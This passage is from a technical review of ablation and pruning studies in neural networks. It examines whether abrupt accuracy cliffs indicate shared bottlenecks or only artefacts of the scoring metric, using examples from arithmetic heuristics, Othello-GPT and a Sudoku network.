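Here $A$ is accuracy. The second order parameter is the entropy of the predicted classes, which is highest when the network predicts all ten classes equally often and zero when it always predicts the same one. Both measures depend only on which class ranks first for each image. If pruning steadily weakens the evidence for the right class, a small fixed preference for one digit will eventually determine the prediction for every image, like the preference for option A in the exam example. Both measures then fall to their minimum without any sudden change in the logits.

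Pesce and colleagues also plotted a continuous score, the average entropy of the output probabilities. This entropy was still changing when the other two scores reached their minimum, from which the researchers infer that some information about the input still gets through. They did not fit the power law to the entropy or to the loss. The power law also implies zero accuracy at the critical point, although guessing among ten classes gives 10%.

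Pesce and colleagues claim a second-order transition, in which the order parameter falls steeply but without a jump. Physicists usually support such a claim by showing that the change gets sharper as the system grows, but this study has only one network of each type. Retraining also affects the result, as healing does after layer removal. They report that without retraining, performance degrades rapidly and the critical behaviour is obscured.

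### The sparsity axis

Liu, Praveen and Sheng (2026), in *Breaking the Compression Barrier*, report accuracy cliffs in several types of image classifier pruned with retraining. In VGG16, a convolutional network, the cliff comes at about 98% sparsity (the share of weights removed) when they prune single weights, and at about 90% when they prune whole channels. In a vision transformer, it comes at about 60%.

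The horizontal axis accounts for some of the abruptness at extreme sparsity. Going from 0% to 50% sparsity halves the number of remaining weights, and so does going from 98% to 99%. If every halving lowered accuracy by the same two points, a plot against sparsity would look flat for most of its width and then drop steeply at the right-hand edge. One set of results for VGG16 fits this pattern. Accuracy fell from 91.3% at 99.00% sparsity to 89.6% at 99.43%, a modest drop of 1.7 points for a network with 43% fewer weights.

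Liu and colleagues also found that the damage is concentrated in a few layers. In one comparison with an unpruned network, about 56% of activations in two layers had changed sign, close to the 50% expected by chance, compared with 28% in the next layer. Every image passes through every layer of a network like VGG16, so if pruning ruins one layer, all outputs fail together, whether the network uses a shared representation or a large collection of separate rules.

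### Flat loss over a smooth decline

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression*, pruned language models without retraining them and measured loss on the reference answers to mathematics, coding and question-answering problems. Loss is a continuous measure, but it stayed flat and then rose steeply.

Accuracy can give a poor picture of a jump in loss, because much of the steep rise can occur after accuracy has already reached its floor. In a test of four models at three levels of pruning, accuracy was 3% or less in 17 of 36 cases. For Gemma 3 1B, the loss on question answering rose from 3.4 to 10.1 nats over those levels.

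In an appendix, Cheng and colleagues compare the loss with a measurement of the weights. For each capability, they identified the coordinates in the intact model that matter most to it and not to the others, then calculated retention, the fraction still prominent after pruning. Retention declined smoothly from the first weights removed, while the loss was still flat. The loss rose sharply when retention fell to 0.04 to 0.10 in the Gemma models and 0.13 to 0.23 in Qwen. They conclude that the loss jumps when retention crosses a threshold specific to each model family.

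The result is attractive because the internal measure gives warning before the loss does. The evidence is preliminary, as they say, because it comes from three models in two families, so only one family can have contributed more than one size. Any quantity that declines steadily under pruning must have some value when the loss rises sharply, so retention would be special only if the same critical value turned up in new models. A range of 0.04 to 0.10 is loose for a constant. A stronger test would be to lower retention by some other means and see whether the loss rises sharply at the same value.

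They also found that, before the cliff, the rise in loss follows a power law once a first-order term is subtracted. The exponent was between 3.2 and 8.7 when they measured deletion by the share of weights removed, so doubling that share multiplies the damage by between 9 and 400. The exponent was only 1.2 to 2.2 when they measured deletion by how much the removed weights mattered for the capability, and doubling that amount multiplies the damage by 2 to 5. Pruning the smallest weights first removes little of importance early and a lot later, so much of the bend before the cliff comes from the order of removal.

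At the cliff, predictions from the slope and curvature of the intact model's loss were off by orders of magnitude. This rules out a simple quadratic change in loss, but not a steep, smooth one.

### Backup components that run out

Backup heads are an example of self-repair, which is one possible cause of a sudden drop in the logits themselves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated an attention layer during factual recall, another increased its effect and partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this head by head in Pythia-1B on a million tokens, comparing each head's direct contribution to a logit with how far the logit fell when the head was ablated. For many heads in later layers, the logit fell by less than the direct contribution, though it usually still fell.

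Suppose an answer has a margin of 6 logits, of which head A supplies 4, and head B supplies 3 only if A is missing. Removing A lowers the margin to 5, a loss of 1, and then removing B lowers it to 2, a loss of 3. In the opposite order, the losses are 0 and 4. The second removal does more damage in both cases, and changing the metric will not remove this effect, because it occurs in the logits. With several backups, the margin would stay nearly flat for longer and then drop sharply when the last backup was removed.

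*Capability-Guided Compression* (Gupta, 2026) describes a similar account of whole models by Ma and colleagues, who argue that models collapse under compression because their redundancy runs out. They place the critical point at 30–45% of the network for pruning whole structures and 55–65% for pruning single weights.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea of a backup that switches on. They had four language models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two "core" neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the core signal in steps and measured how much each of 81 later components contributed to the verdict. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the signal, with 1 for the intact network, 0 for no signal and −1 for the signal of the opposite answer. The contribution of component $r$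 was approximately

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that does not depend on the core and $\gamma_r$ is a fixed slope. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the components, and for 52 of those it was negative. These components push against the core in the intact network, so weakening the core also weakens their opposition, which looks like compensation. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the results at two others fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91).

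If this is right, ordinary compensation makes a curve shallower without adding an abrupt drop. Suppose the core supplies 10 logits and these counterweights subtract 4. Removing the core gradually then lowers the margin at a constant rate, by 6 logits in all. The rate would increase if the counterweights stopped responding, but Ahmad and colleagues saw the response level off only beyond $\lambda=-1$, a range that removing the signal would not reach. On the IOI task in GPT-2 Small, they found the same linear pattern in seven of the ten attention heads that their intervention could reach, and all seven were counterweights. In the four larger models they varied only one or two core neurons, so compensating components could still run out when an experimenter removes many. The result is also an example of a component shared by many answers whose gradual removal produces gradual changes downstream.

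### Activations outside their usual range

Large, nearly constant activations offer a simpler explanation of the critical neurons. Subramanian and colleagues found nine weight positions in OLMo-1B that produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 texts. Qin and colleagues found the same critical neurons in a given model from any text longer than about ten tokens, in five languages. The search that found LLaVA's critical neurons ranked neurons only by activation size. An activation that barely varies with the text can carry little information about it, but later layers may still depend on that activation.

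Layer normalisation is one way they could. Modern language models typically divide the residual vector by its root-mean-square size before each layer reads it. Take a vector of 4,096 numbers in which four have size 1,000 and the rest have size 1:

| Large values left | Size of an ordinary value after normalisation |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.037 |
| 2 | 0.045 |
| 1 | 0.064 |
| 0 | 1.00 |

Removing any three doubles the input that the next layer receives from the ordinary values, and removing the fourth as well multiplies it by almost 16 again. This resembles the result for the four neurons in the Llama models, which tolerated the removal of any three but broke down when all four were removed. The root-mean-square does not depend on sign, which would also explain why reversing the sign of the neurons' activations did so much less harm than zeroing them (a perplexity of 26 against 3,850,000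 in Llama-3.3-70B).

Two checks by Qin and colleagues seem to count against this. They got the same perplexities at three levels of numerical precision and concluded that the neurons are not "scale outliers". The check rules out rounding errors, but an activation can be unusually large at any precision. They also removed the normalisation from one layer of Llama-3.2-1B at a time, and the model still collapsed, but each test left the normalisation in place in the other fifteen layers.

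A better test would replace each critical neuron's activation with its average at the same token position. The cliff should almost disappear if the neurons act as constants, but remain if they carry information that many outputs depend on. Zero ablation can't distinguish these cases because it removes the constant and the information together.

### Stable regions

Researchers who push the residual stream steadily in one direction have described stable regions, where the output barely changes, separated by narrow boundaries where it changes quickly. The scaling experiment shows the same pattern, with almost no effect down to half strength and a collapse soon after.

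Attention can produce such a boundary on its own, because it uses softmax inside the network. Suppose a head chooses between two earlier tokens, and the first leads by a score of $s$. The head gives the first token a weight of $1/(1+e^{-s})$. If it copies 10 logits of evidence for the right answer from that token and none from the other, steady damage to $s$ has this effect:

| Lead $s$ | Weight on the first token | Evidence for the answer, in logits |
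|---|---|---|
| 6 | 99.8% | 10.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 9.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 5.0 |
| −3 | 5% | 0.5 |
| −6 | 0.2% | 0.0 |

This is the same S-curve that distorts probability at the output, but here it changes the logits, so the logit margin and the log-odds also drop abruptly. The head could support a single rule that applies to a handful of prompts.

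## Case studies of heuristics and board-state models

Arithmetic, Othello and Sudoku make good test cases because researchers know a good deal about how networks solve them. They can remove neurons whose role they have identified and compare the effect on different scores.

### Arithmetic as a sum of small rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B and three other language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers in the second half of the network write the answer there. In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to write the answer for any one operator. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. One neuron, for example, responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and slightly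 raises the logits of numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are equal.

They then tested the rules in two ablation experiments, both scored by accuracy. In the first, they zeroed all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy on prompts covered by the rule fell by 29 points on average, from 95%. In the second, for each prompt, they zeroed neurons from several of the rules that covered it. In Pythia-6.9B, zeroing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while zeroing the same number of random rule neurons reduced accuracy much less.

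Both results are what one would expect if the rules' contributions simply add up and the token with the highest logit wins. Suppose the prompts' logit margins have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.43, which gives 95% accuracy. Suppose also that each rule supplies 3 logits to the prompts it covers, through a hundred neurons that add 0.03 each:

| Rules removed | Mean margin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
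| 0 | 4 | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 66% |
| 2 | −2 | 21% |
| 3 | −5 | 2% |

A contribution of 3 logits per rule reproduces the 29-point drop, and the last two rows follow from it. The first removal lowers accuracy by 29 points and the second by another 45, although each removes 3 logits. So the near-total failure in the second experiment doesn't require a bottleneck or any interaction between the rules. Both remain possible, because rules that compensate for one another could produce the same accuracies. Logit margins would be more informative, because if the rules are additive, removing one should reduce the margin by the same amount whichever others are already gone.

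Accuracy usually fell less on the prompts that a rule does not cover, which is better evidence for separate rules. Accuracy could exaggerate this contrast if the uncovered prompts started with higher margins. For example, if their mean margin started at 7 and also fell by 3 logits, their accuracy would fall only from 99.8% to 95%. But a prompt that one rule does not cover is covered by others, so different starting margins are unlikely to explain the pattern across most of the rules.

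Nikankin and colleagues also compared 50 prompts that Llama3-8B answered correctly with 50 that it answered incorrectly. The incorrectly answered prompts had more matching rule neurons on average, but those neurons added slightly less in total to the correct answer's logit. This fits the additive account, in which the result depends on the size of the contributions rather than their number. A fuller test would subtract what the same neurons add to the logit of the strongest wrong answer.

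### Three scores in one study

Accuracy was only the last of three scores in the study. To rank components, Nikankin and colleagues replaced each one's output with its output on a different sum and measured the relative change in two probabilities. If the replacement lowers the log-probability of the right answer by $v$ and raises that of the other sum's answer by $u$, their score equals

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(e^{u} + e^{v}\right) - 1.$$

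The score grows exponentially with the effect, so an average over prompts can depend on a few extreme cases. For example, a component that shifts both log-probabilities by 7 nats on one prompt in a hundred and does nothing on the rest has an average score of 11.0, while one that shifts both by 2 nats on every prompt has an average of 6.4. This seems to have mattered little here, because the most effective components stayed the same when the researchers used logits instead.

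To check that a small set of components was enough, they ablated everything else and divided the correct answer's logit by the highest logit. They call this a proxy for accuracy. When the highest logit is positive, the ratio can be rewritten in terms of the logit margin $m$:

$$\frac{z_c}{\max_v z_v} = 1 - \frac{\max(0,\,-m)}{\max_v z_v}.$$

The ratio is 1 whenever the answer is right, whether the margin is 0.1 or 10. It falls continuously once the answer is wrong, so a plot of the ratio against the amount ablated would have a plateau followed by a slope, even if every removal did equal damage. Adding the same number to every logit also changes the ratio, but not the network's probabilities.

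The selected components scored 0.96 on a scale from 0 (everything ablated) to 1 (the intact network). If the ratio of the right answer's logit to the top logit were 0.5 with everything ablated, a score of 0.96 would mean a ratio of 0.98. With a top logit of 20, the right answer would then trail by 0.4 logits on average, and some answers would be wrong. The high score therefore shows that the right answer's logit stays close to the top logit, but not how often the right answer ranks first.

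### Arithmetic neurons that several tasks share

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give a rival account of addition in GPT-J, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues had studied. They argue that the network represents each number by its position on several circles, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, and adds numbers by rotating around them. When they kept 1% of the neurons and replaced the rest with their averages, the model answered 80% of the prompts correctly.

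In this experiment, ablating some neurons raised the correct answer's logit on average without improving accuracy. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that a few prompts got a large boost and the others none. Another possibility is that the logits of wrong answers rose more. GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were usually off by exactly 10, and its logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so a change that raises the logit for 57 may also raise the logit for 47. If the correct answer is 57 and its logit rises by 1 while the logit for 47 rises by 1.5, the correct answer's margin over 47 shrinks. Kantamneni and Tegmark's score, which they call a logit difference, measures only the change in the correct answer's own logit, so it can't detect this.

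Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B that serves several tasks. Asked which month comes six months after August, the network first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The addition relies on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on every task. The last column is calculated from the reported accuracies and shows how much of the lead over guessing survived:

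| Task | Intact | 28 neurons zeroed | Guessing | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 94.6% | 24.1% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% | 34% |
| Months | 81.3% | 36.8% | 8.3% | 39% |
| Hours | 93.1% | 50.7% | 4.2% | 52% |

The three calendar and clock tasks cover offsets of up to one full cycle. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer instead left addition accuracy at 86.4%, so the damage is specific to these 28 neurons. The breadth of the damage across tasks is good evidence of a shared mechanism, whether or not accuracy drops abruptly. The table can't show which task relies on the neurons most, because the same damage would reduce accuracy by different amounts in tasks with different margins.

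Swapping internal states between tasks supports the same conclusion. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the network's state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the network tended to answer February. Copying that part of the state from questions about months into addition prompts produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases.

These results are consistent with the idea of many small rules. The 28 neurons fall into groups that each compute the sum within one period, and Nikankin and colleagues' rules also include a neuron that detects whether a sum is even. The rules are separate, but many tasks depend on the same set. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found similar sharing between equations, word problems and Python code. When a Llama-3 model solved a problem in one format but failed in another,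 copying the shared neurons' activations from the solved format to the failed one corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. The copied activations come from late layers and may already contain the answer, so this result shows that the formats share a way of producing answers, but perhaps shows less about how the network computes them.

### Othello-GPT and the probability of one move among many

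Othello-GPT predicts legal moves from a list of earlier ones. It was trained on games of random moves, so its best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability. In 2024, researchers looked for neurons that respond to the board patterns that make a particular move legal, and ablated them one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, ablating a neuron lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and raised that of every other square by 0.03%. In the final layer, ablation raised the corresponding move's probability by 15% on average, so those neurons normally suppress legal moves.

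A fall of 1.5 percentage points looks negligible, but a move that shares its probability with many others has little to lose. If all legal moves start out equal and illegal moves have no probability, lowering one move's logit has this effect:

| Legal moves | Probability of each | After that logit falls by 1 | Logit fall that costs 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 8.4% | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10% | 3.9% | 0.18 |
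| 20 | 5% | 1.9% | 0.37 |

The same one-logit fall lowers a move's probability by 11.6 percentage points when there are five legal moves and by 3.1 when there are twenty. The log-odds fall by 1 in every row. Averaging the probability drops over positions with different numbers of legal moves therefore mixes these scales. Even so, the typical effect of one neuron was probably well under a logit, as one would expect if several neurons support each move.

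The 0.03% figure gives almost no information about how specific the neurons are. Othello has 60 playable squares, and if one of them loses 1.5 percentage points of probability, the other 59 must gain 1.5 points between them, an average of about 0.03 each. The average would be the same if the ablation had sharply raised the probability of some of those squares and lowered that of others.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, used a better control. They described each neuron with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, and this worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. For each square they picked two patterns that could make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They zeroed the neurons for one pattern, and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where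 the other one did. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central 4×4 block, with ratios calculated from the reported figures:

| Score | Pattern ablated | Other pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in logit | 1.85 | 0.68 | 2.7 |
| Fall in probability (points) | 6.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Fall in accuracy (points) | 0.16 | 0.065 | 2.5 |
| Probability below 10% of its original value | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 |
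| Probability below 5% of its original value | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Probability below 1% of its original value | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10 |

Singh and colleagues describe the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger for the ablated pattern, which matches the strictest two cut-offs. Cut-offs in the tail of a distribution tend to enlarge a ratio. Suppose the falls in log-probability were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.5 nats, and had means of 1.9 for the ablated pattern and 0.7 for the other. The share that fell below 10% of their original probability would be 2.8 times as large for the ablated pattern, and the share that fell below 1% would be 7.7 times as large, although the distributions are the same in both comparisons. The logits show a smaller difference, with the other pattern suffering over a third as much damage. The rules are therefore partly separate, but the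 ablated neurons also contribute to moves that other patterns make legal.

Accuracy hardly moved because a prediction counts as wrong only if an illegal square ranks among the top $K$, where $K$ is the number of legal moves. In one example, a legal move's logit fell from 8.56 to 4.05, but the illegal squares were at about 2.19, so the prediction still counted as correct. If eight legal moves had started with equal probability, a fall of that size in one move's logit would cut its probability from 12.5% to under 0.2%. An ablation curve scored this way would have a long plateau even as the network almost stopped predicting some legal moves.

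Removing all the rule-like neurons in whole layers sharply reduced accuracy, especially in layers 5 and 6. Accuracy stayed high when Singh and colleagues replaced those neurons with the outputs of their decision trees. The rules therefore matter a great deal together, although losing a few has little visible effect.

The same network also has a shared representation of the board, and Singh and colleagues tested whether it keeps a second copy. After layer 5, a linear probe could read a square's contents with 99.4% accuracy. They deleted the directions the probe used and trained a new one, which scored 33%, no better than guessing among the three possible states, so there was no linear backup at that depth. Probe accuracy only measures what a simple classifier can read, and they did not measure how the deletion affected the network's moves.

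Many local rules also seem to build the board representation. The 2024 researchers saw the network's estimate of who owned a square rise and fall from layer to layer, as it would if imperfect rules were correcting one another. Othello-GPT thus appears to have some rules that build a shared board state and others that use it, and an ablation curve for only one of these parts would not describe the whole network.

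### When one output's loss is another's gain

The link between outputs is easier to see in the Sudoku network. It outputs a placement, such as a 7 in row 3, column 5, and several cells may be solvable at once. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 last-layer neurons that each detect when a particular cell has only one possible digit left, with one or two neurons per cell. In 1,000 positions where two cells each had only one possible digit left, they took the cell the network was about to fill and set its neurons to their average values. The logit of that cell's correct placement fell by 11.4 and its probability fell by 0.59, while the logit of the other cell's correct placement rose by 0.66.

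Since probabilities must sum to one, the lost 0.59 had to go somewhere. If an ablation changes only the logit of output $i$, the probability of every other output $j$ becomes

$$p_j' = p_j\,\frac{1-p_i'}{1-p_i},$$

where the primes mark values after ablation. Suppose the two placements begin at 59% and 41%. Once the first one's logit has fallen by 11.4, the second has a probability of over 99.99%, whether or not its own logit changes. Someone who plotted only probabilities might conclude that the two cells compete, and that removing one cell's neurons improves the network's handling of the other.

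Softmax doesn't constrain the logits, so the rise of 0.66 must have another cause. It may come from the final layer normalisation, which enlarges whatever remains after a large contribution is removed. The rise is small compared with 11.4, and the logits support the conclusion that these neurons serve one cell each.

The network may still identify the correct digit despite the fall of 11.4 logits. The correct digit already ranked first within its cell in 98.8% of cases before the last MLP layer, and the neurons raise the logits of all nine digits in their cell by nearly the same amount. Ablating them would therefore barely change the margin between the correct digit and the other eight. A score based only on whether the next placement is legal would probably also change little, because the network could fill the other solvable cell. The ablation stops the network from favoring that cell for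 its next placement, and only a score that compares the cell with others shows this.

The coupling can also hide a shared failure. If an ablation lowered every logit by the same amount, no probability would change. If it lowered only the logits of the correct placements, their probabilities would fall only as much as those of wrong placements rose. In Othello, the total probability of all legal moves would fall in the second case, whereas each legal move's probability also depends on how that total is divided among the legal moves.

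Following the lost probability can be informative in itself. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons that compute the units, tens and hundreds of a sum. They copied one group's activations from a second sum into the first, expecting only that digit of the answer to change. With 347 + 231 = 578 and 261 + 512 = 773, for example, copying the units group should give 573. They recorded the probability of all eight ways to combine the digits of the two answers. For addition in Llama 3 8B, the changes in percentage points were as follows, with the fourth and fifth columns calculated from the reported figures:

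| Digit copied | Lost by original answer | Gained by intended answer | Gained by other six combinations | Gained by anything else | Intended answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 78.9 | 30.9 | 18.2 | 29.8 | 51% |
| Tens | 57.3 | 22.8 | 8.4 | 26.1 | 33% |
| Hundreds | 77.0 | 45.6 | 6.7 | 24.8 | 68.5% |

Baeumel and colleagues emphasise that the intended answer gained far more than any other combination, which is good evidence that the groups are at least partly separate. But about 25 to 30 points went to outputs that match neither sum's digits in the expected way, so the intervention also caused some general damage, which the share of answers that changed as intended doesn't reveal. The damage is understandable, since the groups together include about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer.

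### Shared constraints in the Sudoku network

The neurons that serve single cells depend on information that many cells share. In 300 positions, Kniazev and Fijalkow altered the directions that encode which digits each row, column and box contains, so that the digit the network was about to place appeared to be already in use. At layer 4, this lowered the correct placement's logit from 16.8 to −7.9 and changed the network's first choice in 99.7% of cases. The new choice was still a legal move 73% of the time. A metric based on legality would therefore have shown only a modest loss, even though the intervention almost always changed the network's answer.

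This experiment measured one placement, so it doesn't show how far the damage spreads. Three ablations of attention heads give better evidence of that. One head attends mainly to columns 4 to 6 and lowers the logits of digits that already appear there. Replacing its output with an average raised the logits of illegal placements by 1.43 in its columns and lowered them by 0.17 in the comparison columns. Ablations of a head for rows 7 to 9 and a head for the central box gave similar results, with rises of 1.69 and 0.94. A head that covers three columns affects up to 27 cells, so many outputs depend on it. But a shift of one or two logits would seldom change the model's choice when one placement leads by a wide margin, so an accuracy curve could stay flat after the head is removed.

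## Which continuous measures suit a test for a bottleneck

Removing one attention head from the Sudoku network can shift the logits of placements in 27 cells without changing any answers. To detect a bottleneck, an experimenter needs a score that reflects small damage to many outputs. It also helps if the score measures damage on a scale where the effects of removing different components add up.

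### Additivity depends on the scale

Suppose a network chooses between two answers. The log-odds of the correct answer are −2 without components A and B, and each component adds 3.

| Score | Intact | One removed | Both removed | Damage from one | Damage from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 4 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 6 |
| Probability | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Loss (nats) | 0.02 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.30 | 2.11 |
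| Accuracy | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In log-odds, the joint damage is exactly the sum of the separate damages. In probability, the separate damages sum to 0.50 but the joint damage is 0.86, so an experimenter might conclude that A and B compensate for each other. The excess looks larger in loss, and in accuracy, neither component seems to matter until the other is removed.

A different starting point can reverse the conclusion. If the log-odds without A and B are −5, the probabilities are 0.73 with both components, 0.12 with one and 0.01 with neither. Removing one component lowers the probability by 0.61, and removing both lowers it by 0.72, much less than twice the drop from removing one. The same experimenter might decide that A and B work in series, so that losing either one breaks the chain, even though each still adds 3 to the log-odds.

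### Interactions that rescaling can remove

Psychologists face this problem when they infer something hidden, such as memory quality, from something measurable, such as the probability of recall. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the level of the other. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many interactions in recall probability can vanish or reverse when the researcher assumes a different curve relating memory quality to recall. In a two-by-two design, only crossover interactions, where the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor, survive every order-preserving change of scale.

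In ablation, the two factors are whether A is present and whether B is present. If removing either one does harm whether or not the other is present, some rescaling makes the damage additive, however unequal the amounts look. No rescaling can make the damage additive if removing A does harm when B is present but helps when B is absent.

Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, add a borderline class, in which one factor seems to have no effect at one level of the other. They warn that a condition at ceiling or at chance can produce this pattern, because small differences are hard to detect there. In the accuracy row of the table, for example, accuracy stays at its ceiling when A is removed while B is present, which makes the interaction look like one that no rescaling could remove.

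Comparing the interaction with each component's average damage is a quick way to check which class a result belongs to. The average is taken over the damage from removing the component with the other present and with the other absent, and the interaction is half the difference between those two damages. The result is a crossover only if the interaction is larger than one of the averages. For probability in the table, both averages are 0.43 and the interaction is 0.18. For accuracy, all three are 0.5, exactly on the border. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014) give a more general warning in *Buy three but get only two* that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two design is always uninterpretable.

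Applied strictly, this rule would let us conclude very little from ablation studies. Masking the first three of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity slightly at each step, and masking the fourth raised it to 1.6 million. Because perplexity rose at every step, it can be rescaled to make the four steps roughly equal. But that scale would treat a rise of 0.02 nats and a rise of 11 nats as the same amount of damage, and nothing about the network suggests that they are.

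We can draw stronger conclusions if we know the shape of the curve relating the hidden quantity to the score, as Loftus also showed. For a two-way choice, loss gets steeper as the log-odds of the correct answer fall. If removing each of two components lowers the log-odds and these effects add, removing both always raises the loss by more than the sum of the separate increases. The curvature of the loss therefore can't explain a combined increase smaller than that sum. If removing either component raises the loss by 2.1 nats, and removing both also raises it by 2.1, their effects must overlap in the log-odds as well, perhaps because the components sit on the same path.

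### A test that works on any scale

Experimenters can go further by setting each component to three strengths instead of two. The table uses an example from Loftus, relabelled here as the probability of a right answer with two components at different strengths:

| | A off | A at half | A at full |
|---|---|---|---|
| B at full | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| B at half | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| B off | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

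There is no crossover, since strengthening either component always helps. With both components at half strength, raising B to full helps more than raising A to full (0.70 against 0.65). With both off, raising B to half helps more than raising A to half (0.45 against 0.35). If the contributions were additive on any scale, B at full with A off would therefore score higher than A at full with B off. It scores lower (0.50 against 0.55), so the components interact on every scale.

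This test, called double cancellation, uses only the order of the scores and makes no assumption about what "half strength" does inside the network. In psychology, noise can easily upset the order, but a deterministic network gives the same logits every time, so an experimenter can apply the test to a single question. With five strengths per component, there are 100 comparisons. Passing them all would not prove additivity, though a single clear failure rules it out. Accuracy is useless here because a single question can only score 0 or 1, so most of the comparisons would be ties.

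### How nearly additive real networks are

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) tested additivity on the scale of logit margins in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*. They removed random sets of components from image classifiers, tens of thousands of times per network, and recorded the margin on each test image. For each image, they then fitted one number per component so that the sum of the remaining components' numbers predicted the margin. They checked these predictions on new random sets.

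In a small classifier with 2,306 convolutional filters, the predicted and measured margins had an average correlation of 0.74 when 10% of the filters were missing. The correlation fell to 0.70 at 12.5% and 0.68 at 15%. In a larger network with 22,720 filters, it was 0.65 with 5% missing. A correlation of 0.74 means the sum accounts for about 55% of the variation between random sets. Some of the remaining variation may come from error in the fitted numbers rather than interaction between filters.

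Adding up the effects of single ablations did much worse, with a correlation of 0.34 in the larger network. An experimenter who removes components one at a time and sums the damage may therefore find a large departure from additivity even where an additive model fitted to random sets works fairly well. The shape of an ablation curve depends on whether damage grows in a straight line as the sets get larger. A good correlation does not establish this, because the sets in each check were all the same size. It shows only that the sum predicts which sets do more damage.

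Research on training data gives some independent support for this choice of scale. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) predicts how a model's output would change if some of its training examples were missing, by adding up a score for each example. It uses log-odds rather than loss, which it calls too non-linear, because earlier work had found log-odds close to linear in this setting. It describes the logit margin as an approximation to log-odds.

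### Two networks with the same accuracy curve

Additivity alone is not enough to identify a bottleneck, because a shared state can weaken in equal steps. For example, two networks could each have 20 outputs and 400 components, with a margin of 5.2 on every output.

- In network A, all the components write to one state variable, which feeds every output. Removing any component lowers all 20 margins by 0.025.
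- In network B, each output has its own 20 rules. Removing a rule lowers one margin by 0.5 and leaves the other 19 alone.

Each removal takes away 0.5 logits in total, so the mean margin falls along the same straight line in both networks. Accuracy depends on the order of removal in B:

| Removals | A, any order | B, one rule from each output in turn | B, random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
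| 160 | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 59% |
| 220 | 0% | 0% | 41% |
| 240 | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 280 | 0% | 0% | 4% |

If the experimenter removes one rule from each output in turn and measures accuracy every 20 removals, accuracy drops as abruptly for the bag of heuristics as for the bottleneck. Random removal spreads the failures out, because some outputs lose their eleventh rule long before others.

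The usual interpretation can even be backwards. Suppose the intact margins in network A are spread evenly from 1 to 9 instead of all being 5.2. Its outputs then fail one after another between the 40th removal and the 360th. The network with the bottleneck therefore has a gradual accuracy curve, while the network with separate rules can still have an abrupt drop.

The margins of individual outputs separate the two networks after a single removal. In A, 20 margins move together, and in B only one does. A simple way to count them is

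$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j |\Delta_j|\right)^2}{\sum_j \Delta_j^2},$$

where $\Delta_j$ is the change in the margin of output $j$. This effective number of outputs is 20 for every component in network A and 1 for every component in network B. Spreading out the intact margins doesn't affect it, because it depends on how far each margin moves and not on when it crosses zero.

A high count does not prove there is a bottleneck, because damage that upsets the whole network, for example by changing the size of the residual stream, also moves every margin. Even a little of this damage inflates the count. If a rule in network B lowered its own output by 0.5 and shifted the other 19 by 0.02 each, $N_{\text{eff}}$ would rise from 1 to 3. The experimenter therefore also needs to check whether outputs that should not depend on the suspected shared state change.

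Shah and colleagues' fitted numbers would suit this kind of count, since they give every component an effect on every image. Their editing experiments show that some components have narrow effects. They removed eight of the 22,720 filters, which cut accuracy on images of chain-link fences from 66% to 20% while preserving overall accuracy. They had searched for filters with this effect, so the result is only weak evidence of how narrow a typical filter's effects are.

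### Judging the measures

The toy comparison suggests four requirements:

- The measure should be linear in the components' contributions, so that the same damage counts equally at the start and end of the curve.
- It should not saturate, whether the network is confidently right or confidently wrong.
- It should have a separate value for each output, because a mean is identical in networks A and B.
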